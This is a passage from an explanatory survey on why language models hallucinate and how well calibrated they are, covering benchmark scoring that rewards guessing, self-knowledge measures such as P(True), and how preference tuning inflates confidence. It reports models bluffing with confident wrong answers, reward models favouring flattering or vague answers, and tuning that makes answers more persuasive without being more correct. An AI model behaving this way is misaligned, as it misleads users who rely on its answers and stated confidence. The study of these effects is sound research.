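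Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator to give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* contrasts their account with a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as any mismatch between a computable model and a computable true function, and prove that no language model can avoid it on every input. The two results seem compatible, because Xu's definition presumably counts an abstention as a mismatch, while Kalai and colleagues treat it as a valid reply.

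### Why abstaining never pays on a right-or-wrong test

The theorem concerns base models, so it does not explain why models still hallucinate after post-training. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Yet when they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

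The researchers compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so even a student with no idea does better on average by guessing than by leaving a blank. On a thousand questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will get about three right and give about 997 false answers, and it will still rank above a model that abstains on all of them.

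The two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA fit this pattern. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test for the Nature version. They found that o4-mini, which almost always guesses, got 20.6% of the questions right, while GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, got 16.0%. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini.

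The researchers examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the 2,500 expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, where reporting that a piece of software could not be repaired scores the same as submitting a broken repair.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

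Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. Some other tests reward caution. A question in one test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the argument only requires that the scores developers compete on reward guessing.

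### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p-(1-p)L$$

from answering. This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

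$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table gives the expected score for a model that is 60% likely to be right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 paper prints the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would in fact make guessing worthwhile above 67%. The Nature version has the correct figure of 3. (The earlier text also has the model abstain when its chance of being right is above the target, where it must mean below.)

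The American SAT once penalised wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this rule because separate hallucination tests attract little attention. Whether a model that often abstains outscores one that often guesses depends on the scoring rule, so when the penalty isn't stated, developers can argue about which rule is fair. When it is stated, the same model can do best at every penalty by answering only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold *t* set by that penalty, and abstaining otherwise. The researchers call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to report its confidence as a number.

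In the Nature version, the researchers tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four models, at first without telling the models how the answers would be scored.

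| Model | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Score at penalty 1 without the method | Score at penalty 1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The method lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score when the test deducts a point for each error. A developer who cares about accuracy rankings would leave it out, even though it prevents errors.

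When the researchers put the scoring rule in the question, the method improved the results at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the instructions tell the model always to guess, so the researchers replaced the abstention step with one that picks the better of the two answers. The gains of one or two points in accuracy at zero therefore come from a different procedure. The table also shows that a penalty favours the method even when the question doesn't mention it.

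Stating the rule changed the models' behavior. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the method rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method even when told the rule, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions, so success on a test that includes one might not carry over to ordinary use. Scoring responses as right, wrong or abstained also doesn't measure how serious an error is or allow for partial answers such as "sometime in autumn". A long biography with one wrong date would get the same score as one with ten.

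### Whether benchmark scores drive training

A leaderboard doesn't adjust a model's parameters, and in OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. In the Nature version, they write that developers use scores throughout their work to choose data, architectures and training methods, and then to decide which model to release. This is plausible, but their experiment only shows what an accuracy ranking would favour. They don't measure how developers responded to such a ranking or how much of a model's guessing arises in this way.

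*The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* distinguishes between how benchmarks affect the choice of models and how rewards affect training. Fairer benchmark scoring would change which models developers pick, but it would change the training signal only where developers also train on the benchmark, as some do with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Reforming the leaderboards could therefore leave much of training unchanged.

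The exam argument is strongest for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the scoring rule is the training signal. The checking program gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong number. A model that guesses will sometimes get the reward for a correct answer, and training makes those guesses more likely. This happens even without a leaderboard, and developers could change the reward without waiting for anyone to reform the benchmarks. In preference tuning, the reward for an honest "I don't know" depends on whether the judges like it.

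There is also evidence that leaderboards don't fully determine what developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, while accuracy was still the usual headline measure. OpenAI evidently accepted the model's lower accuracy, which the argument predicts.

A further criticism is that the account doesn't separate incentive from ability. A model may invent an answer because training rewarded it for guessing, or because it can't retrieve the fact and has no way to notice that it can't. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but analyse only the training objective, and such an analysis can't show how much each cause contributes. Its own design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but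 the honest reply differs, so missing knowledge can't easily explain a difference in the model's behaviour.

### Whether a model can tell when to abstain

Better incentives will help only if the model can tell which answers to withhold. *Incentives or Ontology? (2025)*, a rebuttal to OpenAI, argues that it cannot. The paper attributes hallucination to the architecture, which it says represents statistical relations between words and cannot detect that a statement lacks support. On this view, a benchmark that rewards abstention would teach the model to produce "I don't know" as a pattern of text, in contexts resembling those where it earned a reward. The paper accepts that this might remove some errors, but says the model "cannot determine when an abstention is appropriate".

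The GPT-5-mini results in the Nature version count against this claim. With no scoring rule in the question, the model answered about 37% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those answers right. When the researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered almost everything. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Both runs used the same model, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the gap between their results.

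The rebuttal could still be right that abstention is a learned pattern. But a pattern that mostly withholds wrong answers partly serves as an internal check, whatever its origin. A single set of short factual questions cannot show whether the pattern would hold on unfamiliar kinds of question. The pattern was also not especially accurate on this set, since more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong.

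## The view that models learn how reliable their answers are

When GPT-5-mini abstained on SimpleQA, it mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong, so it must have had at least a crude signal of which questions it could answer. Some researchers argue that a base model should already have an estimate of its own reliability, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each answer is right. Later training could teach the model to act on this estimate, but could also damage it.

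### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported early evidence for this view in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. At Anthropic, they tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, almost all base models. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". A model can choose from a list by comparing the options, but "none of the above" also requires it to judge whether any of them is right.

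For questions without answer options, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "True". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

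Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. This may be because small models make cruder mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues also suggest that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge because they lie close to its boundary between right and wrong. That would be a problem for any check that shares its parameters with the process that wrote the answer.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a prediction made before the model answers. The researchers added an output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. To get the training labels, they had the model answer each question 30 times and counted the correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model, first after training on trivia questions only and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python.

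| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A signal trained on trivia alone transferred very well to arithmetic but only weakly to stories and school mathematics. It was often poorly calibrated on new tasks, usually because its values were too low.

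P(IK) depends on more than the wording of a question. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, but this rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. To test whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on trivia questions that only it could answer and 0.41 on questions that only model B could answer. Model B averaged 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. These differences show that P(IK) partly reflects what each model knows, but it probably reflects general difficulty to a large extent.

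Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models tuned with RLHF, which appeared badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes a model's probabilities more even, removed most of the problem on three different tests. Changing the temperature doesn't alter which option a model ranks first, so in this case RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of adjustment couldn't repair.

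### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

P(True) and P(IK) work best after examples or extra training, so they don't show how much a base model learns about its reliability from prediction alone. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues at Apple, November 2025) studies this question by measuring how much a model's answers vary.

Token probabilities are awkward to use for open questions because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The researchers therefore measure semantic confidence. They ask the model the same question 50 times at temperature 1, so that it draws each token with the probability it assigns. They then group the replies by meaning and take the share of the largest group. If 35 replies give Paris, 10 give Rome and 5 give Berlin,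 the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 70%. For short mathematical answers and worked solutions, a program extracts and compares the final results. For other replies, another language model reduces each one to a short answer, and for factual questions it also decides which answers match.

A model is semantically calibrated if the largest group of answers is correct on 70% of the questions where the model's semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

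This kind of calibration is compatible with the proof by Kalai and colleagues that base models must make errors on rare facts. If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability for an unknown birthday, the most common date in 50 replies will usually appear only two or three times. Its semantic confidence is then 4% to 6%, which correctly indicates that the answer is a guess.

### Why a lower loss should bring calibration

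Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a badly calibrated model. Suppose its semantic confidence is 70% on a set of questions, but its leading answer is right on only 60% of them. Suppose we then move 10 percentage points of probability from the leading answer, in all its wordings, to everything else, so that the totals become 60% and 40%.

On the 60% of questions where the leading answer is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, it falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average loss falls by about 0.023 per question. More generally, if the confidence is *c* and the leading answer is right a fraction *a* of the time, the best shift of this kind saves

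$$a\ln\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

which is zero only when *a* equals *c*. A badly calibrated model could therefore lower its loss without learning any new facts, just by correcting its confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no shift that depends solely on its confidence would reduce its loss. They then assume that next-token training has already made every such improvement that the model can easily learn. Earlier theorems only partly support this assumption. It is plausible for base models because developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care more about the number of errors than the loss, which may be why some classifiers are severely overconfident.

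The remaining difficulty is that a language model can change its answers only one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, in any wording, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token. It therefore needs to estimate how likely it is to end up answering "Paris" before it has written anything, but it doesn't need to know whether Paris is correct. The researchers prove that a model with running estimates of this kind could make the adjustment with little extra computation, but they don't prove that models learn this computation during training.

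The account predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't rule out calibration after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but it gives no reason to expect it, because these methods don't minimise cross-entropy. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model works through a hard problem in writing, because the model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already made versions of these predictions, so their new contribution is mainly a single explanation for them and a broader test.

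### Results from more than 650 evaluations

The researchers tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, along with a few others, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (the school-level GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five example questions with answers in the desired style, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. They ran more than 650 evaluations, using up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and 50 replies to each question.

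| Style of answer | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in a phrase or sentence | Calibrated in nearly every case | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Chain of thought, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Underconfident | Overconfident |

Base models answering directly were calibrated even on SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's older models. They were about as well calibrated when they replied in a sentence as in a phrase, which suggests that the calibration concerns the answer and not its wording. Size and accuracy also made little difference. A weak model can be well calibrated if its wrong answers vary enough, and some models with under a billion parameters were remarkably well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with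 size, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend in semantic calibration.

Comparing base models with post-trained ones in general doesn't show which part of post-training harms calibration, so the researchers compared three versions of one model with 7 billion parameters: the base model (Mistral-7B-v0.1), a version further trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained with both imitation and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The account predicts this, because imitation still uses the cross-entropy loss and DPO does not.

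The Mistral comparison covers only one family of small models, however. In the abstract of the 2026 ICLR version, the researchers attribute the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is broader than that comparison supports. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence for the broader claim. It found that different kinds of post-training all harmed the calibration of a model called Olmo 2, although it measured confidence by average token probability.

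Chain of thought makes base models underconfident, which is an unusual failure and a safer one for users than overconfidence. When a base model worked through a GSM8K problem 50 times, its most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the attempts reached other answers. If 25 attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter, the semantic confidence is 50%, while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%. The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning therefore improves the most common answer but makes its semantic confidence a less accurate estimate of the probability that it is right.

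The most direct test of the explanation added a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. The researchers trained the adapter to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. They did this for each of the three answer styles, giving 15 cases. Where the adapter predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both worst for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This supports the idea that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answer, but 15 cases from one model family and one dataset can't rule out other causes.

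### Semantic confidence as an internal check

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) also stresses this. A model with the same confidence on every question has an AUROC of 0.5, like the flat forecaster described earlier. A model that is 90% confident on half the questions and 30% confident on the other half, and is right at those rates, is just as well calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.81.

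The averages can also hide differences between subjects. Among answers given with 70% confidence, 90% of those about geography might be right but only 50% of those about drug doses. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a base model to be calibrated on each dataset separately if it can tell the datasets apart, and their results on four datasets fit this. Even so, a model that is calibrated on a whole dataset may not be calibrated on questions about a particular drug.

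Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest to catch by sampling. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all agreed with it. They tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings, as a way to detect these errors. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that did not. The low scores are almost true by definition, since an error that never varies has no spread to measure. Larger models made fewer varying errors but no fewer constant ones, which is more worrying than the low scores.

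These models were post-trained, and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers agree more often. A semantically calibrated base model would rarely be wrong when all its answers agreed, because full agreement counts as 100% confidence. Asking the same post-trained models whether their answers were true, as in P(True), gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on the constant errors. A model can therefore contain some information about an error that its repeated answers do not reveal, though that information was not enough for a dependable check in these tests.

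An internal check also needs some independence from the process that produced the answer. Semantic confidence has very little, because it comes from running the same process again, so 50 replies are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows that wrong answers can agree more often when a model reasons. It tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same parameters. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% of the time with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. When the comparisons were limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, nine had enough problems to analyze, and the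 rate rose in all nine.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer, so majority voting remained about as useful overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its repeated answers are more likely to agree on the same mistake. This differs from the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models with a chain of thought. The two results don't conflict, because Althoubi measured agreement among wrong answers, not calibration. Qwen3's post-training may also explain the difference.

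Semantic confidence by itself also doesn't change what a model says. A model with 70% confidence in Paris answers Paris in about 70 of 100 conversations and another city in the rest. A user who asks once sees a single answer, with no sign that the next might differ. To use the signal, someone has to sample repeatedly and compare the results. Kalai and colleagues tested a method on SimpleQA that takes little compute: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Nakkiran and colleagues used 50 answers and acknowledge the compute this requires.

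The share of the largest group also slightly overestimates the model's confidence. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true confidence is 50%, but the larger group in 50 replies will contain about 56% of them on average, because the split is rarely exactly even. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* by choosing the answer from one set of replies and measuring its frequency in another. On five commercial models, this usually gave better calibrated confidence than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Agreement between answers therefore remains informative after post-training, even if it is no longer well calibrated.

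Using a model's confidence signal doesn't ensure better answers. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers in a vote, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote, and the weighting changed the outcome in only 1.5% of cases. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, higher confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's tokens, predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

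The theory assumes that questions resemble the training text, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. The results for P(IK) are a reason for caution, since that signal worked well on trivia but was only slightly better than chance on stories. Semantic confidence needs no training of its own, so it can't overfit to trivia in the same way. But Nakkiran and colleagues tested it on four datasets of ordinary mathematics and factual questions, not on questions unlike anything in the training text.

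Widely repeated falsehoods are a problem even on familiar subjects. In the argument that reducing loss produces calibration, an answer counts as "right" when it matches the text, even if the text repeats a misconception. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a dataset that covers common misconceptions.

Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they used a multiple-choice format, where the model saw the true answer next to popular false ones. Choosing the true answer from a list is probably easier than producing it unprompted. They also caution that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". In the Great Wall example, where 80% of the passages contain the falsehood, about 40 of 50 replies would repeat it. Anyone who judged reliability by how often the replies agreed would trust that falsehood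 more than a true but obscure fact on which the model's answers were divided.

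## How preference tuning changes a model's confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were usually well calibrated when they answered directly. But the chatbots people use have also gone through preference tuning, which can change both the probabilities a model gives its answers and how sure it sounds.

Researchers who want checks to come from outside the model expect preference tuning to make answers sound more certain without making them more accurate, at least where judges can't recognise errors. Kalai and colleagues' account implies that the effect should depend on whether judges prefer a confident guess or "I don't know". Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason for a base model's calibration to survive a method that doesn't minimise cross-entropy. When they compared three Mistral models, only the DPO version was badly calibrated.

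Overconfidence after tuning would fit all three views, so finding it doesn't show which is right. They disagree more about whether the tuned model still has a useful estimate of its own reliability. If the base model had one, tuning might inflate the model's confidence while still leaving it more confident in most right answers than in wrong ones. If the base model never had such an estimate, there would be none for a better reward to recover.

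### From comparisons to probabilities

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two answers to the same question, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a judge prefers either one is 50%. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The predicted chance depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, and no particular score marks an answer as correct.

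RLHF then looks for a model π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the quantity to be maximised equals β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term is fixed, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise. DPO aims at the same optimum.

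Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds in favor of the first answer start at 1.5 to 1. Tuning multiplies them by e², or about 7.39, which gives 11.1 to 1. The probabilities are now about 92% and 8%, although nobody has supplied new evidence about which answer is true.

| β | First answer's new probability if its reward is higher by 1 | First answer's new probability if its reward is lower by 1 |
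|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 48% |
| 1 | 80% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 17% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Evidence also changes probabilities by multiplying the odds. By Bayes' rule, finding a document that was 7.39 times as likely to exist if the first answer was true than if it was false would justify the same move from 60% to 92%. Preference tuning makes this move based on how much judges like the answer. At a β of 1, it multiplies the odds by the judges' odds of preferring the first answer, which are 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 1. At a β of 0.5, it multiplies them by the square of that factor, as two independent pieces of equally strong evidence would, and at 0.1 by its tenth power.

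The harm depends on how closely the reward tracks correctness. If judges always recognise the right answer, tuning moves probability to right answers and can improve both accuracy and calibration. But suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in its leading answer on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them. If the reward always favours the leading answer only because it is more detailed, confidence rises to 92% while accuracy stays at 60%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.32.

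The ranking of answers can stay the same despite this. If every leading answer gets the same bonus, those that started with higher confidence still end with higher confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change and a simple correction can restore calibration. Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the miscalibration in their RLHF models in roughly this way, by raising the temperature. A bonus that varies for reasons unrelated to truth is more damaging because it can change the ranking, and rescaling the final confidences can't change it back. For example, an answer that starts at 80% and gets no bonus stays at 80%, while one that starts at 60% and gets a bonus of 1 rises to 92%.

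The formula also applies to tone. Suppose a model states a date flatly half the time and adds "I'm not certain" the other half. If the flat version's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the tuned model will state the date flatly 88% of the time, even though its evidence for the date hasn't changed. Training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, so these calculations are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

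### What judges and reward models favour

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes research by Leng and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in RLHF often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. A model trained on these scores learns to be overconfident.

Style can also raise an answer's score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Ordinary answers make it hard to isolate these features because, for example, a longer answer often contains more information. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature.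 They used 100 questions per feature and compared the majority of three human judgements on each question with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. They differed least for lists, which people also liked, and most for jargon and vagueness, at more than half the time. The commercial models chose the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people did so in about half.

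Some of this bias could come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly this small preference for jargon and developers tuned a model against it with a β of 0.1, tuning would raise the odds to the tenth power, turning 1.19 to 1 into 5.8 to 1. A model that had used jargon in half its answers would then use it in 85% of them.

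DeVilling's argument that raters reward an informed tone covers only part of the problem, since a reward model can come to favor such a tone even when its raters don't. When the exaggerated feature was the main difference between two answers, its presence correlated slightly negatively with human preference, at −0.12 on average, but positively with a reward model's preference, at +0.36. The reward model had apparently learned to reward features that merely accompanied good answers in its training data.

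These pairs differed in style, not correctness, so they don't measure how often a reward model would prefer a false answer to a true one. Vagueness is the stylistic difference most closely related to truth. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that judges may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false.

Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF could make answers more persuasive to human evaluators without making them more correct. Research on ordinary users has produced similar findings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people agreed more with a chatbot's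 incorrect answers when it was warmer. They continued to rely on the chatbot when they had fact-checking tools, and some never used the tools. Paid raters, who compare two answers side by side, may be more careful than casual users.

### Calibration and accuracy before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains a well-known early example of this effect. In its plots of confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the base model was very well calibrated, but the model was much less so after reinforcement learning.

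Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with six newer open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They also tested each tuned model with and without the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, to see whether the format was responsible. Developers train chatbots on conversations in this format, and earlier researchers had tested tuned models only with it.

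| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without chat format | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
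| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, tuning without the chat format added 3.7 percentage points to accuracy and 0.13 to the ECE. The chat format added another 1.1 points and 0.03, so it explains only a small part of the increase in ECE. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, with an ECE of 0.42 at 58% accuracy, which is about what a model would get if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer.

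A user who accepts every answer would be better off with the tuned models because more of their answers are right, but the models' probabilities would often mislead a user who relies on them to decide which answers to check. The results don't settle whether the tuned models are worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The reported Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse for all six models. But it mixes calibration with this ranking ability, called discrimination, so inflated confidence alone can make it worse.

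The comparison also covers all the training between the base model and the finished one, including imitation of example answers and, in some recipes, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can also encourage confident guessing. The smaller Mistral comparison is better evidence against preference tuning in particular, because it separated imitation from DPO.

The problem remained when the researchers asked the tuned models how confident they were. They asked each model about each of the four options in turn, using P(True), a percentage, or a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". With all three methods, all six tuned models were less well calibrated than their base versions. In the chat format, every tuned model's stated percentages were also less well calibrated than its P(True), so the percentage a model writes may not accurately reflect its internal probabilities.

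### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

A useful check should give the same result for an answer regardless of who wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by presenting the same answer to the same question either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, then asking the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

| How the researchers asked | Extra confidence in "own" answers, average of six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
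|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The size of the effect varied widely. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident in answers labelled as its own, while Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident. The average effect also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA, and a version of MMLU without answer options.

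The researchers call this "ownership bias". They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer. But in the main experiment, the researchers supplied all four options, three of them wrong, and labelled each in turn as the model's reply. Confidence rose even though the label carried no information about what the model would have chosen.

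Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

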